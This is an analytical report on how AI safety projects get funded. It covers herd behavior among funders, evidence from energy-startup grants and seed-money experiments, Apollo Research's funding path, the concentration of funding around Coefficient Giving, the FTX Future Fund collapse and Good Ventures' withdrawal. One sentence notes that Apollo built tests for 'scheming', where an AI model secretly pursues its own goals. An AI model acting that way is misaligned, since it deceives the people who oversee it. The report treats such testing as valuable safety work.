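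*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Before anyone's private information is counted, restaurant A is slightly more likely to be better, but 99 of the 100 have private information that favors B. The one person whose information favors A happens to choose first and goes there. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so the second also picks A because of its slight initial advantage. Everyone else follows for the same reason. If the second person had followed their own information, the other 98 would have gone to B, the better restaurant.

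When people copy each other, the group can be only slightly more accurate than one person deciding alone. In the simplest model that Bikhchandani and colleagues use, if each person's private information is right 70% of the time, a long line of people settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for one person alone.

Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing each other's choices. Grantmaking.ai's organizers considered this for their reviewers but decided against it.

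Cascades are also easy to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a small piece of public news can break one, because a long run of identical decisions may rest on what one or two people knew. In the funding example, a published result as informative as one funder's approval would bring a refused team's chance back to 25%. The next funder who liked the team would then put its chance at 53% and fund it. So a founder with ten refusals may need only one good result to get a fair hearing again.

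Real funders know more than these models assume. SFF's evaluators read each other's notes, so they can see whether a colleague studied the plan or just recognized the founder's name. Funders also talk privately, which can spread good information or one person's bad impression. The models are most useful as a warning against counting approvals without asking how each funder reached its decision.

### What happened to energy startups

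Some of the best evidence on first grants comes from the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), which gives small companies grants to develop new technology. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate office then decides how many will get money. The average competition has about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. The officials don't know where the cutoff will fall, so a company just below it should be much like a company just above it. If the two do very differently afterwards, the grant is probably the reason. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

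*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used these rankings from 1995 to 2013 and found that a first-stage grant roughly doubles a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), found that a $150,000 grant raises that chance from 10% to 19%. More than two-thirds of the effect came within two years.

Howell thinks the grants worked mainly by paying for prototypes and tests, and doubts that they certified quality. The officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed, so investors had no good reason to treat an award as a sign of quality. Winners could later compete for a second grant of up to $1 million. If awards certified quality, winning twice should have impressed investors even more, but the second grant had no clear effect on venture capital. Howell also interviewed about 30 investors,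 and nearly all said they learned little from the award itself. One called the grants "completely immaterial" unless they gave a company time to prove its idea.

Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, is one of Howell's examples. It won a first grant in May 2011 for engineering and prototype tests, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive credited the test results and did not think the award had certified anything.

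This evidence doesn't rule out certification. The rankings show that investors should have ignored the awards, but they may not have done so, and they may not like to admit that a government award influenced them. Still, the weak effect of the second grant is hard to explain if the awards had much prestige.

The study is relevant to small AI safety funds because the first grant, $150,000 for about nine months of work, is close to what BlueDot and TAIF offer. The effect was also strongest for the youngest companies. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, found that each award a company had already won reduced a new grant's effect on its patents by about 20%.

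The findings probably apply best to companies like TamperSec, which can build a device and let a customer try to break into it. A policy institute has nothing similar to test, so its later funders must rely more on other people's opinions. AI safety funders also know and respect each other, while venture investors and energy officials mostly don't. Certification is therefore likely to matter more in AI safety than it did for energy startups, at least for nonprofits.

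A similar study in AI safety would have to be much larger than any recent grant round. In grantmaking.ai's round, for instance, 33 applicants got money and at least 58 others had a reviewer's endorsement but no grant. If the grants were as effective as those in Howell's study, about six applicants in each group would later raise money. With numbers that small, the difference between the two groups' success rates could easily be luck.

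### What refusals do to people

Studies of scientists suggest another explanation for later success, which is that people who miss out may stop applying. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a funding competition in which applicants just above the cutoff later received more than twice as much money as those just below it. The paper attributes this gap partly to losers no longer competing and partly to winners having more resources to spend on applications.

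The disadvantage doesn't always last. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compares scientists who narrowly won or missed NIH grants. Those who missed out received an average of $290,000 less from the NIH over the next five years, but the gap disappeared in the five years after that. University scientists usually have a salary in the meantime, but a founder without one may have to give up long before the gap closes. Funders could therefore do some good at almost no cost by encouraging promising applicants to try again.

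### What happened when a university already had some of the money

In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) use "seed money" to mean donations that a charity already has when it asks the public for more. They wrote to 3,000 fairly rich households in Florida on behalf of a new environmental policy center at the University of Central Florida. They randomly divided the households into groups of 500 and asked each group to pay for a $3,000 computer.

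The letters differed in how much of the price the center said it already had. The center also promised half of the groups a refund if they didn't raise enough. This table combines the groups with and without that promise.

| Money already raised | Number of gifts from 1,000 households | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | $581 |
| 33% | 64 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 82 | $3,260 |

More seed money attracted more and larger gifts. Offering refunds increased donations by only about 21%, and the center had to return the money in two of the three groups offered them.

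Seed money may reassure donors that the project will reach its target, so their gifts won't go to waste. List and Lucking-Reiley think it may also persuade people that a charity is good, because seed money worked just as well when donors were offered a refund, which should provide the same reassurance. The letters did not name any earlier donors, so a famous name can't explain the result.

Raising the seed money from 10% to 67% cost an extra $1,700 per computer and attracted about $1,340 more in donations, or 79 cents for each extra dollar of seed money. A funder who already wanted to support the center would welcome the added donations, but a charity that used its own savings as seed money would lose money.

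This study is less informative for AI safety founders than Howell's. Someone mailing a $30 check has little reason to investigate a charity, while a foundation considering $500,000 can interview the founders. The value of completing a budget applies best to their situation. If a team needs $300,000 to hire two people and already has $200,000, the next donor's $100,000 makes both hires possible. The same $100,000 would achieve much less if it were the team's only money.

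### Apollo Research's path to investors

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with eight people. A month later it received $1,535,480 for startup costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). The Survival and Flourishing Fund and three regrantors also funded it that year, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — General Support* records a larger grant later.

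| When | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 |
| 2023 | SFF | $490,000 |
| August to December 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $335,000 |
| After the first grant | Open Philanthropy | $2,178,700 |
| Announced January 2026 | Investors led by 50Y | Not public; Manifund estimates about $20M |

Most of the regranted money came in two donations, of $200,000 and $100,000, according to Manifund's payment records. The regrantors were Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch.

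Apollo had little time to produce results before its first few grants, so the funders must have relied mainly on the founders, their plan and perhaps each other's opinions. The order of the grants can't show whether Open Philanthropy's decision influenced the regrantors, because several people who knew the field could have reached the same conclusion independently.

By 2026 investors had much more evidence by which to judge Apollo Research. It had built early tests for "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals, and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Apollo said it had more investor interest than it could accept. The early grants probably helped most by paying the people who built and ran these tests. In its Manifund proposal, *Apollo Research*, the team said it would probably have 15 to 30 people by the following June if it could raise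 enough money.

Connections may also have helped. The investors included Macroscopic and Juniper Ventures, which already specialized in this area. A founder with respected backers can more easily get a meeting with such firms. But 50Y, which led the round, may have cared more about the product Apollo planned to sell.

Manifund estimates a tenfold return on its regrants to Apollo, based on its guess about the investment round. As with Timaeus, the estimate measures growth in Apollo's funding without showing how much of it the regrants caused. Manifund calls this success "less exciting" than some others because Apollo already had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

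Neuronpedia is a clearer example of a small first grant. It got its first funding, $2,500 from Manifund, in July 2023, when it was planning a game about the insides of AI models. It later switched to building free research tools, which the LTFF, AISTOF and SFF all funded. The tools were quite different from the original idea, so the first grant can hardly have shown these funders that the tools were worth supporting. It may have helped by keeping a capable developer interested.

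### When funders defer to each other

Funders disagree about how much weight to give each other's decisions. Some of the Timaeus regrantors deferred to Hubinger, while Gleave didn't want others to defer to him. Both attitudes make sense, because a regrantor with a $50,000 budget can't investigate everything, but a donor who follows several regrantors needs to know which of them investigated a grant themselves.

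The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) encourages other donors to use its judgement. Its list of extra recommendations from the 2025 round included another $100,000 for Timaeus if donors added $5 million in total, and $450,000 if they added $15 million. Such a list both certifies an organization and introduces it to donors, so it would be hard to tell which persuaded someone to give. SFF asked donors who made large gifts after reading the list to get in touch, which could at least show whether anyone followed its advice.

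Endorsements are weaker evidence of quality when people have other reasons for giving them. Habryka told Chen that many people strongly endorse Longview because they worry that its donors' money would otherwise not go to charity at all. Habryka was planning a rival service and offered no figures, but the general point is fair. Before relying on a recommendation, a donor should ask whether the person would have given it even if they thought the grantee was mediocre.

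### When everyone expects somebody else to pay

A large first grant can also discourage other donors. Economists call this "crowding out", and they call it "crowding in" when one funder's money attracts more. Wallsten, in an earlier study of the SBIR program, concluded that its grants had displaced private money. Howell found no such effect on average, and the winners' success did not seem to hurt the losers.

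AI safety donors have more reason than private investors to hold back, because they lose nothing when somebody else pays for a project they like.

The earlier probabilities show how this can cancel out the benefit of certification. Suppose a donor can give $200,000 to one of two teams. Team A has no other prospects and a 20% chance of being good. Team B has a grant from Coefficient, so its chance of being good is 47%, but the donor thinks there is a 70% chance that Coefficient will also pay for its next stage. The donor's money would then make a difference to team B only 30% of the time:

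| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the team is good | 20% | 47% |
| Chance that nobody else will pay | 100% | 30% |
| Chance that the gift funds good work nobody else would pay for | 20% | 14% |

The donor should choose team A, even though team B is more than twice as likely to be good. Team B is the better choice only if the donor thinks the chance that Coefficient will fund it is below about 57%. If every donor expects Coefficient to fund team B and it doesn't, team B gets no funding.

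This problem also arises inside the S-Process. Habryka warned Chen about evaluators who avoid ranking an organization highly because they expect their colleagues to fund it first. A funder who reads everyone's reasoning before making the final decision, as Tallinn does, can notice this and give such evaluators less money to direct. But SFF's evaluators can also have good reasons to discount an organization that has other backers, as Orthogonal did in 2023. An evaluator who honestly thinks another grant would add little can look exactly like one who is trying to save their own budget.

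Founders can reduce the confusion by telling donors what they have raised, what it pays for and what they still need. "Coefficient is paying for two researchers until next June, and we need $150,000 for an engineer" is much more useful than "Coefficient supports us". They should also ask the first funder whether it would pay for the engineer if nobody else did. If it says no, the founders can ask for permission to tell other donors so.

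## The effects of concentrated early funding

Coefficient gives more than all the other funders in Manifund's overview combined, so a founder it turns down has less than half of the listed funding left to apply for. In 2025, Coefficient gave $409 million of the $566 million listed, or about 72%. For 2026, it expects to give $1 billion of $1.85 billion, or about 54%.

### Money, people and beliefs

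Both percentages are rough. Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis or GTR, and its table leaves out some smaller funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which lists about $7 million in grants for 2025. Double counting barely affects the percentages.

Coefficient's 2026 share depends heavily on two uncertain forecasts. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it was finalizing in June, and Longview gives $60 million again instead of $200 million, Coefficient's share will be 63%.

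Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's share. Dividing 1 by that sum gives an "effective number" of funders, which would be 10 for ten funders of equal size. For the 13 funders on Manifund's list, the effective number is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, or 2.4 with the lower forecasts. The field's money is therefore becoming less concentrated, but it is still about as concentrated as if it came from three equal funders.

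The number of funds overstates the diversity of funding, because some donors finance several funds. Moskovitz is providing $29.03 million of SFF's 2026 Main Round, or 46%, and planned to give about $5 million in the first Lightcone Commons round. Coefficient also gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot says it has raised.

Adding Moskovitz's direct gifts to Coefficient's billion dollars raises the share only from 54% to 56%. The gifts matter more to founders without connections, because Moskovitz and Tallinn are putting roughly $78 million into two of the six funders that take general applications. Those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026.

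The number of decision-makers is harder to measure than the amount of funding. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI teams, so a founder can approach several of them, but they share managers and a strategy. SFF has 12 evaluators, but the three on its Freedom Track directed $31.2 million in 2026, about half the round. SFF had expected them to direct $2 million to $4 million.

Some people also have roles at more than one funder. Lowe Lundin, who runs TAIF, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, both evaluate for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program.

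Independent funders can still make the same mistake if they share the same beliefs. Zvi Mowshowitz warns new donors that large regranting organizations tend to be conservative and make "correlated mistakes". Funders disagree about what to do. Tallinn, for instance, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, while Macroscopic cares about the welfare of AI systems. But many of them expect very powerful AI soon, and if they are wrong, they will have rushed many projects for no good reason.

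Nobody seems to have measured how similar funders' judgements are. A simple test would be to have several funders independently rate the same 50 applications, then see how often they agree.

### Are first grants as concentrated?

Early funding for new AI safety organizations is probably not concentrated if each grant counts equally. Timaeus, ChinaTalk, Neuronpedia and Exona all started with money from Manifund's regrantors or BlueDot. Small funders make many small first grants, while Coefficient's total funding includes renewals worth tens of millions of dollars.

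Counting dollars gives a different answer, because Resolution's first grant alone is far larger than everything the small funds give in a year.

Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety funding, could help settle the question. At its launch, it covered more than 1,800 recipients, according to *Announcing Trace*. Somebody could use it to find out who made the earliest grant to each one. The result would be rough, because *Trace* includes estimated totals for funders that don't report their grants, and AI assigned most of its cause-area labels.

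A founder can start with $100,000 from regrantors, but few funders other than Coefficient can pay for a staff of 20. Dependence on Coefficient may therefore begin with an organization's second or third grant. A founder who expects to need Coefficient's money later has reason to care about its opinion from the start.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly seemed to have a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund, whose money came mainly from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including about $20 million for AI projects.

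FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The FTX Future Fund's team had resigned the day before the filing, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund probably could not honor many of its commitments.

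When FTX collapsed, grantees who were still waiting for their money lost it. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. He had won a $158,000 grant to pay for it and expected the money in time for his first bill. His college gave him until January 31 to find other funding. He couldn't, and left the next day with his place on hold.

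Grantees who already had their money might have to return it, because under US bankruptcy law a court can order people to return payments they received in the 90 days before a bankruptcy. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused, though it did not mention the Future Fund specifically. A lawyer told Reuters that about a dozen recipients had contacted him about grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and many planned to wait and see.

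Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed projects such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, this equaled everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure had already spent almost all of its FTX grant. The estate rejected Lightcone's settlement offer and filed a formal complaint.

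Most other grantees were at risk of being sued until November 2024, when the FTX estate's two-year deadline ran out. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that recipients should be safe if the estate had not filed a complaint against them and they had not agreed to extend the deadline. Grantees outside the US might have to wait longer, and one in New Zealand planned to wait out a six-year limit there. A new organization can't safely hire people with money that a court might order it to return.

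### How the loss spread

FTX's collapse also hurt founders who had never applied to it for money. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and related community building, and expected the pause to last about a month. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it wrote that it would have to become more selective because many more projects now needed its money. Its own funds had also shrunk as stock prices fell.

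About a week of bad news at FTX had made it harder to get money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy still invited FTX's grantees to apply for emergency support, including those who wanted to set aside their FTX money for creditors. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* warned that a sizeable fraction of applications might not succeed, though staff would consider the value of stability.

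One reader asked Open Philanthropy to promise to cover any money that grantees had to repay to FTX, but Open Philanthropy did not plan to. Another reader pointed out that such a promise could encourage lawsuits, since an estate has more reason to sue a student if a rich foundation will pay.

Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help people affected by FTX's collapse change careers. It listed support for organizations separately, such as $350,000 over three years for research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalize. The total is hard to work out from these records, but Open Philanthropy clearly helped some of the people who had lost FTX funding.

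FTX's failure is an awkward example for critics of concentrated funding, because FTX had made the field's funding more diverse. Grantees need funders that won't fail at the same time. Suppose an organization needs $1 million a year and can get it all from one funder or $250,000 from each of four. Each funder has a 10% chance of stopping in any given year.

| What the organization loses | One funder | Four independent funders |
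|---|---|---|
| Some money | 10% | 34% |
| At least half | 10% | 5% |
| Everything | 10% | 0.01% |

With four funders, the organization loses a grant more often but hardly ever has to close. However, if one donor finances all four funders, or all four stop giving when AI stocks crash, the chance of losing all its funding goes back up to 10%.

### Good Ventures leaves some fields

A funder can also leave while it still has plenty of money. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. It said its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many areas, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and it accepted that it was probably giving up significant opportunities.

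A large funder can severely harm a small field by cutting even a small share of its budget. For example, five percent of Coefficient's 2025 AI giving would be about $20 million, five times what TAIF expects to give in 2026.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas, so readers tried to compile one in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy's post about the decision. One commenter named wild animals, invertebrates such as shrimp, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Potential donors who wanted to help had to rely on comments like this to learn which groups were affected.

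Moskovitz told critics that every grant used up his attention, tolerance for stress and political influence as well as his money, and that he had less of those to spare. He felt responsible for what his money paid for and had disagreed with Open Philanthropy's judgement too often to defer to it by default. Others kept describing this as concern about bad publicity, a description he thought too narrow.

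Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use, was one of the organizations that lost Good Ventures' support. In an appeal to donors quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Lightcone wrote that Good Ventures would no longer fund projects involved in almost any amount of "rationality community building". FTX was also gone, so SFF was the only one left of Lightcone's three biggest funders.

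Lightcone asked the public for $3 million and raised more than $2.1 million, which was enough to survive, though an organization with fewer supporters might well have closed. A year later, Habryka (2025) asked for about $2 million in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* to get through the next year.

Lightcone also says in its appeal that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety and existential risk thought LessWrong was well worth funding. If so, the donor overruled the experts whose knowledge is supposed to be the main advantage of a staffed foundation.

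Good Ventures later changed its mind on some areas. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it was open to supporting work on digital minds again. It would also consider more right-of-center AI policy work and some research on the long-term future, case by case. Digital minds had other possible funders in the meantime, including Macroscopic, but Good Ventures reconsidered too late to help founders who needed money in 2024.

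### Can grantees criticize their funder?

A founder with one main funder has a reason not to annoy it. It is hard to know how often this stops people from speaking up, because there is no record of what they chose not to say.

Some anecdotal evidence comes from FTX. In the comments on the resignation letter, Habryka wrote that people who had warned him about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty seemed afraid of retribution and insisted on confidentiality. Habryka passed on some warnings in private but said he "did not speak out very publicly". Although he distrusted FTX, Lightcone had taken its money, partly because he wanted to depend less on Open Philanthropy and expected FTX's money to come with more freedom than other funders' grants.

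These people had reasons to fear Bankman-Fried in particular, so the case is weaker evidence about ordinary foundations. But when Habryka described how Good Ventures' withdrawal was affecting people at and around Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

There are also counterexamples. One commenter said MIRI had published a great deal of criticism of Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder over the years, and the commenter did not think this had hurt MIRI's chances of more funding. Habryka told Moskovitz in 2024 that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' giving as a whole was "quite bad for the world". Two years later, Moskovitz was one of the first donors to Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

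MIRI and Habryka were well known and had other supporters, though, so their experience doesn't prove that criticism is safe for a founder in the first year of a new organization, who has neither advantage.

The same commenter proposed that grantees publish any reservations about a funder when they accept its money. Taking the money would then no longer look like an endorsement, and if the funder stopped giving soon after, outsiders could ask why. This might work for an established group, but a new founder would probably find it easier to speak freely after getting a grant from another funder.

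### Ideas that don't get started

A dominant funder can influence research without telling grantees what to study. If people expect it to reject work on digital minds, for example, they may never write the proposal. This effect is hard to measure because there is usually no record of proposals people decided not to write.

Funding for politically awkward work is especially vulnerable when it comes from a famous individual. Moskovitz said he was anxious about retribution for his spending on national politics. He also described how critics in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. In 2019, his foundation had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin. A public statement helped only a little. After such an experience, a donor would understandably avoid anything that might cause another argument.

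Other funders have limits too. SFF won't work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and it won't recommend money for work likely to "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Most people would support the first rule, but the second could be a problem for a protest group, since successful protests nearly always anger some people. The group's chances of SFF funding then depend on how a few of SFF's organizers interpret the rule.

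Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to bring in more funders, is the best-documented case of a large funder discouraging a new project. Habryka says Open Philanthropy's staff repeatedly gave the impression that SFF and Lightspeed were a waste of time. After about six months of delays, the staff told Lightcone they would fund only its work on LessWrong. Habryka stopped working on Lightspeed largely because of this.

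Another commenter thought Open Philanthropy's decision was reasonable, since Tallinn was already paying for these programs and was the natural person to support them. Habryka replied that Lightspeed was meant to attract donors beyond Tallinn, and that he had asked only for development and running costs. Moskovitz told Habryka he was sorry if Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged such efforts, and accepted much of the responsibility for the time the field had lost. Lightcone Commons, which does much of what Lightspeed was meant to do, launched about three years after Lightspeed's only round.

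Founders may also copy a large funder's priorities without being pressured to. One commenter on the Good Ventures decision knew people who treated Open Philanthropy's budget allocation as proof of what mattered most. But that allocation partly reflected the donors' personal preferences, and some of the reasons for it were private.

Adapting a plan to a funder's advice can improve it, because a grantmaker who has seen dozens of similar projects may know why this one will fail. The worry is that founders will drop a better idea because it looks harder to fund. Coefficient could learn how often this happens by asking founders to describe their best idea before they read Tailwind's list, then checking how many switch.

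### The case for a dominant funder

The best argument for concentrated funding is that some projects, such as Resolution, need more money than small funders can pool. Coefficient Giving can also tell a successful group to plan for much faster growth and then pay for it. Epoch AI's three-year renewal from Coefficient, for example, is worth more than twice its support over the previous four years.

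A single large grant also saves work. Raising the same budget from five funders with procedures like Coefficient's would take a founder about 100 hours instead of 20. The five funders would each call the same references, though some of this duplication is useful.

A central funder can also hold back a harmful project. One commenter on the Good Ventures decision worried that a field with many funders can't do this, and recalled how quickly FTX had funded projects that embarrassed everyone else. If each of five independent funders has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 41%. Five funders also give a good but unpopular project five chances at funding, so having more funders helps most when the worst outcome is wasted money.

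Expertise and speed are weaker arguments for concentration. A fund needs good staff to be expert, but it doesn't need half the field's money. Manifund's regrantors can decide in days with small budgets, and Coefficient became faster by reducing the number of people who approve each grant. Expertise and speed are good reasons to give skilled grantmakers authority, but those grantmakers could work just as well for several funders.

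### New donors or new deciders?

Some remedies bring in new money, while others give existing money to different people to distribute.

| Remedy | New donors | New deciders |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient advises other donors | Yes | Few |
| Moskovitz gives through SFF | No | Yes |
| An endowment for an independent grantmaker | No | Yes |
| SFF's matching pledges | Some | Some |
| Lightcone Commons | Some | Some |
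| GTR and Astralis | Yes | Yes |

New donors protect grantees against suddenly losing funding. Open Philanthropy said in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* that its work with other funders had brought "a surprising degree of early success". By October 2025 it expected to be able to fund its most promising options whether or not they suited Good Ventures. But if the same staff advise all the donors, a founder those staff dislike still gains no independent source of funding.

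Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff could ever ignore Moskovitz's reputation when they advised other donors. He thought a new donor with more than about $200 million should set up a separate organization, perhaps with some of the same staff. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and offered to leave the board. He is probably right about the source of his power, so leaving the board wouldn't change much until another donor of similar size arrived.

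Adding grantmakers gives unusual ideas another chance at funding, even if the money comes from the same donor. When Moskovitz gives through SFF, a founder can win his money without convincing Coefficient, but Moskovitz can still stop giving the next year.

One proposed remedy for concentrated funding is for Moskovitz to give an independent grantmaker a single large endowment that he could not take back. Moskovitz said he had suggested this himself, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for the grants. The Boudin episode suggests his team was right. Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation, but thought it would still make funding more diverse. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea if other donors never appeared.

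The endowment still looks like a good idea for a donor who can tolerate some blame. A $100 million endowment could give away $10 million a year for at least ten years, which is more than twice what TAIF expects to give in 2026. Its managers could fund critics of Coefficient without worrying about their own budget. But the managers could also become complacent, since nobody could withdraw the money if they chose badly.

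The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers matching pledges partly to make grantees more independent, but these mainly help groups that can already raise money. GTR and Astralis diversify funding more because they bring in new donors and new people to choose grantees, though both are still small compared with Coefficient. New funders can also fail to deliver the money they announce. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money had materialized.

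Grantees could do more to find donors themselves if somebody paid for it. One commenter pointed out that nonprofits typically get just enough money to do their work, while fast-growing companies often spend 20% to 60% of their budgets on sales and marketing. The commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy put 20% to 40% of its money into helping the field find other funding. That seems far too much, but adding even 5% to a $700,000 grant would give a founder $35,000 for part-time fundraising help.
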